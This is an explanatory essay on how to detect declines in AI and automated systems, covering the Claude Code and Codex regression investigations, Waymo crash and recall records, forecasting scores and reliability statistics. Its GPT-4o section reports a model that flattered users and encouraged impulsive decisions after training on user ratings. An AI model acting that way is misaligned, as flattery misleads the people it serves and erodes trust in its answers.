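In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

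The first began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a million-token context window (the text a model can take into account at once). This affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

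The second bug, from 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A person who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed it. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

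Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were. Suppose misrouting lowered a request's accuracy by 50 points, which would be a severe fault. Average accuracy across all requests would fall by only 0.4 points (0.008 × 50) in early August and by 8 points (0.16 × 50) in the worst hour. For a model that normally scores 80%, a tester would need about 440 runs before the change and 440 after it to detect the 8-point fall, and about 158,000 before and after to detect the 0.4-point fall. Small checks for changes would also usually miss the fault at the early August rate, since ten requests an hour would reach a wrong server in only about 8% of hours.

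The errors were spread unevenly across users. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages then tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests are misrouted and get bad answers. If the errors fall at random, about 550 users get at least one bad answer, but only about nine get more than three. If each user always returns to the same server, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes, so people who found Claude suddenly useless and people who noticed no change could both have been right.

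Misrouting also varied by host: it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these problems. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude could still pass a task affected by a bug because it often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints also jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two.

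Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and added a check for stray characters before deployment. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to develop better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. The technical detail makes its explanation of these three bugs convincing, but outsiders can't check its broader claim that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day.

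### Three changes to Claude Code

The next episode, in March and April 2026, involved the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, so someone testing the models that way would have found nothing wrong.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because, on high, the model sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic explained the change in the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default while complaining that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

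The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The session still contained a record of the model's actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own daily use all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

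On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

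The 3% figure is the weakest part of the account. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs, and one evaluation out of many may well differ by chance, though the drop in both models makes chance less likely. Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to delete a sentence, because doing so has almost no downside.

At least one of the three changes was active for about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, but the changes reached different users at different times. The longest-lasting change affected people who kept the default effort setting, and the worst bug affected people who left sessions idle. Together, the changes looked like a general decline with no pattern.

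Anthropic's remedies this time mostly involved testing the product that customers use. More of its staff must now use the exact public version. Anthropic also runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and gives changes that might reduce quality a longer trial and a gradual release. It improved its automated code reviewer after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the deletion bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not.

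### The search for one cause in Codex

OpenAI had investigated its own coding assistant, Codex, six months earlier. Complaints had grown since the GPT-5-Codex model launched in September 2025, although the company's own use and main product statistics showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a working week proposing possible explanations and testing them one by one. They found no single large fault.

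OpenAI did find small problems with Codex. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI took it out of service. A bug in the way Codex restricts the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The model also did worse the more often a session went through compaction, in which Codex summarises a conversation that has nearly filled the context window and continues from the summary.

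The team also tested successive versions of the Codex program, two months of changes to its instructions, and the effect of web search, but none explained a decline. They compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months and found only two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance. Users had also complained of slowness, but average response times had improved, though in a few sessions the model was retrying tasks with increasingly long time limits.

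Part of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. A growing share of sessions involved compaction, and users were connecting more outside tools. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of requests in fresh conversations and 60% in compacted ones. If compacted conversations grow from 10% to 30% of the total, its overall success rate falls from 78% to 74%, even though its success rate in each kind of conversation is unchanged. A fixed benchmark would show no change, but users would be right that their results had gotten worse.

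A week's search can't rule out a large fault, and some of the evidence was indirect. For instance, the team looked for bad hardware partly by checking which users kept coming back, but people stop using a program for many reasons. The team did test the instructions and program versions directly on the live systems, so a major cause is unlikely to be there. OpenAI then set up a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance in real use.

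### GPT-4o's flattery

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025 worsened the model's conduct more than its skill. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, but it could presumably still write code and solve equations about as well as before.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's flattery partly to a new training signal. During training, the model writes answers, and various signals reward the better ones. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

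Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the evaluations and the user trial. The update reached everyone on 25 April. By the 27th, OpenAI knew something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions. It began restoring the old version the next day.

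The tests did not measure this fault, so more runs of them would not have helped. Dilution did not hide it, since it affected the whole service. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, written by someone whose team had built tests for this kind of behaviour, agrees that OpenAI should have had such a test, but asks what it would have shown and whether the rollback solved the problem.

OpenAI said it would treat bad model behavior as a reason to block a release even when user tests look good, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and announce small updates too. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

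### What user complaints can detect

User complaints led to both Claude investigations, while Anthropic's own tests showed no problem. Complaints have advantages over a benchmark because they come from people using the finished product on the live servers. These people use it in an enormous variety of ways, such as leaving a session idle over lunch, and can recognise faults that nobody thought to test for.

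A complaint is most useful when an engineer can trace it. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that staff could trace a bad conversation to the machine that had processed it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. Users can also collect good evidence themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted away from researching a problem before editing and towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit the causes that Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed every claim in the audit.

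Most complaints are much vaguer. In May 2026, users reported that GPT-5.5 had got worse in Codex. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes posts in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said his team had fixed two issues that could explain a decline over about 48 hours. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one user was sure the problem remained but couldn't say what it was. In another, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a user who had seen no decline asked which of five models the complaint was about.

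*A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* tested the complaints by running the same 21 tasks on 5 and 18 May. The model solved 19 the first time and 18 the second. This is not evidence of a lasting decline, but the second run came two days after the fix, so it can't show whether the complaints had been right. Even on the worst day, a test of only 21 tasks would have detected only a very large fall in quality.

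Polls of users aren't much more reliable than individual complaints. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports on a poll by the technology site Android Authority about Google's AI models and assistant. Of more than 1,200 voters, over 60% said that Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said it hadn't, and 14.6% were unsure. The sampling error would be about 3 points for a random sample, but readers chose whether to vote. If just 20% of readers thought Gemini had got worse and they were six times as likely to vote as everyone else, the poll would still show 60%.

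Android Authority's poll question also asked whether Gemini "has gotten worse", and the site had already run an item about Gemini getting "dumber". The reported answers, including 5.6% from people who don't use Gemini, add up to about 100%, so there was no separate answer for people who thought it had improved. The poll shows that many readers were dissatisfied, but to show a decline, Android Authority would have needed to ask the same question earlier, and preferably about rival products too.

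It helps to compare complaints about one product with complaints about its rivals, because there are always some complaints. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected Reddit posts from a single week in August and found users unhappy with Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude. The site exists to document AI's faults, so it would probably have found enough material in any week. A sudden increase in complaints about one product, like the one on 29 August 2025, is better evidence that quality fell than the fact that some users are complaining.

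Many of those posts were about prices and usage limits, but complaints about limits can be relevant to quality. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning probably also made users reach their limits sooner, because it forced the system to process old text again. Other complaints about limits may be unrelated to quality. Codex Resets, a site that logs Sottiaux's announcements, records one episode in which users reached their limits faster because of a change to how Codex reused stored text, and it doesn't mention worse answers.

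The retailer can't count on complaints to reveal a decline in its refund agent. A programmer can see bad code on the screen, but a user quoted by InfoQ points out that damage in an automated process may stay hidden until several tasks later. Customers will complain about refunds that are too small, but probably not about ones that are too large. An agent that started approving every refund might even receive better ratings, as GPT-4o did.

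### Notices and code changes since mid-2026

A count of "degraded performance" notices on developers' public status pages will include outages and miss quiet declines in quality. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, which at first listed the affected services but gave no cause. A month later, Anthropic posted *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), which concerned requests that returned errors, not worse answers. A customer's software detects a failed request immediately and can try again, but a wrong refund looks like any other refund.

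Because Codex's code is public, outsiders can see some unannounced changes. In July 2026, OpenAI updated the instructions and context-window data that Codex uses for GPT-5.6. The developer sayan-oai explains in *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144* that the main version already had the update but the stable version did not. Two customers could therefore have used the same model with different instructions, depending on which version they had installed. The checks listed with the change are 40 passing software tests and two inspections of the data, none of which measures the quality of the model's work.

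The November complaints about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were about new versions, so they are not evidence that an existing model declined. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compared the models with opponents on the same tasks and found that they wrote and reasoned much less than their predecessors. micjm infers that OpenAI tuned them to save money. That is possible, and the Claude Code episode shows that less reasoning can lead to worse work. But a better model may also need less reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on Epoch AI's index that month.

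### How often such declines happen

No one can work out from these reports how often quality declines, because no one knows what share of declines gets reported. A decline becomes a published case only if users notice it, the company investigates, its engineers find a cause and the company decides to write about it. If 80% of declines got through each of these four steps, about 41% would end in a report, and two reports would represent about five declines. If half got through each step, only one in sixteen would end in a report, and two reports would represent 32 declines.

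The selection also favours faults that are easy to notice. Users are more likely to report a Thai word in an English answer than a two-point drop in accuracy that affects everyone, although the drop may do more damage in total.

Similarly, counting published cases would be an unfair way to compare companies, because it would make the more open ones look less reliable. Anthropic wrote a long account of its April 2026 problems, while OpenAI, according to Editor J, dealt with the May decline in Codex in a few posts and never said what the two issues were.

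Chauvin and colleagues found just under one suspected change per endpoint per year, which is the closest figure to a rate of decline. Their count may include improvements, and it leaves out changes to harnesses. A reliable estimate would require graded tests of many live products on a fixed schedule, with all results published, including those from weeks when nothing changed.

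## Operating records in driving and forecasting

An operating record counts successes as well as failures, so it can give a failure rate, which a collection of published failures cannot. How useful that rate is depends on how people keep the record.

An operating record has to include every attempt, since 20 wrong refunds are alarming out of 200 but tolerable out of 200,000. It also has to include how each attempt ended, and customer complaints alone aren't enough to establish that. Any comparison between the agent and employees has to be fair, which it isn't if the agent handles simple returns and the employees handle disputes. The system also has to stay the same long enough for its past results to be a guide to its future ones.

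Few records of language-model agents meet all four conditions. Records from driving and forecasting come closer, because US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, and the path a hurricane took eventually becomes public knowledge.

### Waymo's injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Its totals imply about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 for average drivers over the same distance. The analysis counts crashes regardless of who caused them or whether the injured person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot.

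With 183 crashes, the 95% margin on Waymo's rate is about 15% either way, so chance has little effect on the comparison. The reduction is between about 79% and 85% if the human baseline is right, but that baseline is difficult to build.

Waymo uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways, and counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but its rate would appear twice as high if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

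The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure for human drivers by 0.68. It also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair baseline is five. A fleet with a rate of four would then look worse than human drivers against the unadjusted average, but better against the adjusted baseline.

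The method appeared in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation. Waymo's results by city show how much the human baseline matters. Its rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but it is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and only 71% below it in Phoenix, because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

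The correction for unreported crashes is the least certain step because it applies one national estimate to every city. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury rate look better, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 driverless crashes and found that the car was empty in 52% of them. Someone was hurt in 28% of all these crashes and in 44% of those with a passenger in the driverless car, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars had always carried someone, and injuries had risen in the same proportion, its injury rate would be about 1.04. This estimate is rough, because trips with passengers differ from trips without them, but it is still 72% below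 the human baseline, and 59% below if we also drop the correction for unreported crashes. Airbag data support the same conclusion, since airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which one went off in any vehicle.

An outside comparison also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, as Jang reports. Police-reportable crashes include many minor ones, so this result is not directly comparable with the 82% figure.

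The average driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so old cars explain little of the difference. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on these streets. It doesn't show how they compare with sober, attentive drivers, who have no comparable crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

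### The freeway bar

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, but its comparison with human drivers still covers only surface streets. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

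The problem came back when Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesman as saying that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

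Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other cities and recalled its software in all 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. Its cars kept operating on California's surface streets.

The bar doesn't contradict the injury record. Nobody was hurt in the autumn closed-lane incidents, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if the comparison had included freeways. An injury record includes only the dangerous mistakes that hurt someone, but a car that drives into an empty work zone at night has made the same mistake as a car that drives into an occupied one.

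Even when a record includes a rare condition, its average can obscure poor performance in that condition. Suppose 0.1% of a fleet's miles are in construction zones, and its crash rate there is twenty times its rate elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would be only 1.9% higher than if construction zones were no more dangerous than other roads, so a road worker could not use it to judge the danger there.

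The incidents don't give a failure rate for construction zones, because these accounts don't include how many closed lanes Waymo's cars handled correctly. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so the cars could conceivably be better than people even at this. But the regulator was also judging whether Waymo had fixed the problem. Waymo had told NHTSA in July that its new software recognised construction zones better, and the autumn incidents showed that the problem remained. Barring the cars only from freeways was reasonable, given their good record and the known problem with construction zones.

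### Hurricane forecasts

Human forecasters and computer models can be compared on the same hurricanes, whereas human drivers and robotaxis never drive exactly the same miles. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. Afterwards, specialists use all the available observations to reconstruct the storm's actual path, called the best track. A forecast's track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best track position at that time. Its intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds.

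The center scores its own forecasters and the main models in this way every season. It compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so missing the difficult storms can't improve a model's score. It also scores a simple statistical forecast, based on the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms, as a baseline for judging whether a more complicated model adds anything.

The center has used AI models since June 2025. In November 2026, Agence France-Presse reported that the center ranked Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, and that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's track errors were smaller, by up to 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as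 good. The official forecast is a demanding standard because the forecasters can consult the models before they issue it.

Part of one season is still a small sample. Ten storms might produce 300 forecasts, but if a model predicts that a storm will turn north and the storm keeps going west, many forecasts in a row will probably be wrong. The 300 forecasts may therefore carry little more information than ten independent ones. Results over several seasons are better evidence, unless the developers have changed the model so much that the early results no longer apply to it.

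### Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, rules out contamination by asking about events that have not happened yet. People and programs submit probabilities, and Metaculus scores them when the outcome is known.

Metaculus scores one team against another on a question by taking 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If one team said 60% and the other said 49%, the first leads by about 20 points, which was the average lead of professional forecasters over the best bots in spring 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, about the difference between saying 60% and saying 59.8%.

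Wilson calls the result a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. If the difference on a single question typically varies by 40 points, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 8 points, so either team could be several points better. The fall from 20 points is harder to explain by chance.

AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as Agence France-Presse reported the following month. No AI had previously won the contest, which was open to both people and machines. First place in one contest is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because winning against a large field usually takes luck as well as skill.

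These results describe a changing group of programs, because the ten best bots of 2026 may not be the same as those of 2025, and their makers can replace the underlying model between contests. A company that wants to use one of these bots to forecast sales would need that bot's own record, preferably on questions about sales.

### How much a clean record proves

The records above contain enough errors to measure. But some failures are so rare or serious that a system's owner hopes for a record with none.

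If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. Any failure rate above about 3/n would therefore make a clean record less than 5% likely, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound and call this the rule of three. After 300 refunds without an error, the retailer can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At 1,000 refunds a day, a 1% error rate would still mean about ten wrong refunds daily.

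In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover this distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

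Even a fleet safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance rises to only 22% for a fleet with half that death rate, and to 74% for one with a tenth of it. To measure a death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

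Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock required, but their calculation assumes no deaths. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human death rate they used also covers freeways and rural roads. Waymo considers its mileage too small to judge deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. It had 95% fewer crashes in that combined category, or about three where average drivers would have had 58. Its death rate is therefore likely to be lower than that of average drivers, but the combined figure doesn't measure deaths separately.

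The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Cars in one fleet share their software, so if one misreads a line of cones, the next car to arrive may do the same. The seven construction-zone entries on 18 May were therefore probably not independent. To show that Waymo's cars enter closed lanes less than once in 1,000 encounters, they would need clean passes at something closer to 3,000 different sites, rather than 3,000 passes by one set of roadworks.

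A Bayesian calculation is even more discouraging about long clean records. Suppose that before the first trial we consider every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After n successes, the chance that the next m trials will all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 correct refunds, the chance that the next one is correct is 99.9%, and the chance that the next 100 are all correct is 91%. The chance that the next 1,000 are all correct is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly even. After any long run without errors, the chance of an equally long second run is also about even, so a clean year gives only about even odds of another.

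### Evidence about the design

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this result to software such as aircraft flight controls, for which the target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For even odds of running a billion hours without a failure, the software would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low.

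Engineers start with some evidence about a system's reliability, such as how they built it, how similar systems performed and which properties they have proved mathematically. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but doubted that it could justify a figure as extreme as one in a billion. Good development methods reduce faults, but nobody had shown that they reduce them to any particular number. Backup programs written by separate teams help less than one might hope, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

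For less extreme targets, prior evidence can make a large difference. Suppose it justifies 90% confidence that a system has no fault of a certain kind, and therefore never fails in that way. In the remaining 10% of cases, let x be the chance that a faulty system nevertheless gets through n trials. After n clean trials, the chance of another n is

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The chance of no failure in the next n trials is lowest when x is about 0.49. If x were much smaller, the fault would probably have appeared already, and if it were much larger, the fault would probably stay hidden during the next n trials. The minimum is 97%, compared with about 50% under the uniform prior. If the prior evidence justifies only 50% confidence, the chance is at least 83%.

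In 2019, Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They argued that earlier calculations of the miles required had ignored what engineers know before road testing begins. To avoid false confidence from a convenient prior, they made the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that knowledge.

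The disagreement is then about how to justify the 90%. This is difficult for a neural network, because its developers cannot rule out a fault by reading its parameters, but much easier for the ordinary software around it. If the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above $100, an engineer can inspect that rule and test its few cases, whatever the language model does. The retailer then needs its operating record mainly to measure how often the agent makes smaller mistakes.

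### Records after a software update

A clean record applies only to the version of a system that produced it, because an update can introduce a new failure, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows. Waymo's software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this change interacted with the older feature so that the software could treat a car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. Police issued 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, though there were no collisions. The fault had not appeared in the millions of miles driven with earlier versions.

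Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began to review whether that fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty version was widely used for about two months, compared with about a year between the fix and the review, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped sharply.

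One cautious policy is to reset the record to zero after each software update. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would then need more than a year without an update to reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and known faults would go unfixed during that time. The opposite policy is to combine the miles from all versions. Waymo does this for most of its safety research because dividing the miles by version would make each estimate less precise. It adds that recent miles make up a growing share of the total.

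Combining crash data across versions is reasonable for judging Waymo's overall effect on safety, but it is a slow way to detect a bad release. Suppose a new version doubled the injury-crash rate over its first 10 million miles. It would have about 13 crashes instead of seven, but the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Tracking the version separately would give a good reason to investigate, because 13 or more crashes would happen only about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed.

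The retailer could treat the old record as prior evidence and ask how likely the update was to do harm. Suppose one update in twenty introduces a fault that affects 1% of refunds. The chance of such a fault on the first day is then 5%, however long the old record is. If the new version handles 300 refunds correctly, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The same 300 refunds would barely lower the chance of a fault that affects one refund in 100,000. A trial after each update can therefore restore confidence about common mistakes fairly quickly, but confidence about rare ones has to come from the design or from a very long period without changes.

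### Compliance logs and measurements

Much of the public data on self-driving cars exists because regulators asked for it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people too readily treat such data as a measurement of performance. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when automated driving ended and a person took over. A company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer disengagements than one that looked for difficult junctions, even if its cars were worse. The reports also left out simulation, private roads and some work in other states. California describes the reports as records of each company's activity and does not offer them as a ranking.

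NHTSA's crash reports don't include miles driven, so a company with more cars can report more crashes even if each car is safer. The reports also cover much smaller incidents than police records do. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Most human drivers wouldn't report such a minor collision to the police, so comparing Waymo's raw total with police records would be unfair to Waymo.

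Even apparently objective fields in a crash report can mislead. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the self-driving car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was. The difference is probably because fleet operators send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, however small the damage. Greater damage to the self-driving cars is a less likely explanation, since they were usually stationary when other vehicles hit them. Companies also use different codes for the same thing. For driverless operation, Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for only "None" in the 2021 to 2024 data would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies.

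Reporting rules also change. Waymo (2025) notes that an amendment to NHTSA's reporting order took effect in June 2025, so a change in the number of reports after that date may not reflect a change in driving.

Compliance data can still be part of a good measurement. Waymo's comparison uses the same NHTSA reports, but it adds miles driven, includes only outcomes that police records also cover, and builds a baseline for the same streets. Lin and colleagues would want anyone making such a comparison to state these choices before interpreting the data. They also point out that the company operating a system usually has both the best data and an interest in the result.

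That interest can affect even the descriptions of crashes. Jang had a language model read the operators' written accounts and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Although the model was instructed to consider only the contact, its answers still tended to follow the operator's framing.

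Records of AI agents are generally less complete than this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists missing denominators and doubtful comparisons among the typical weaknesses of companies' accounts of their own products. For example, a company may announce that its agent has issued two million refunds without stating how many requests the agent received or how many of the refunds were correct.

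The retailer's own payment log has the same problem. It lists every refund the agent issued, but it doesn't record whether each customer was entitled to the money, and it leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refused. To measure the agent's performance, an employee could check 300 randomly chosen requests a month, including ones the agent refused. If the agent handled all 300 correctly, its error rate that month was probably below 1%.

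## One-off approval and continued monitoring in medicine and regulation

Medicine is a good field for comparing one-off tests with longitudinal monitoring because researchers have published results of both for the same products. A hospital that buys a predictive model normally gets the developer's test results with it. The hospital can later learn from its own records what happened to the patients the model scored, but this can take weeks and the records may be misleading.

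### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients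 with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

Only 843 of the 6,971 patients with alerts (12%) had sepsis, and all but 183 of those 843 had received antibiotics in time anyway. Staff would therefore have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late.

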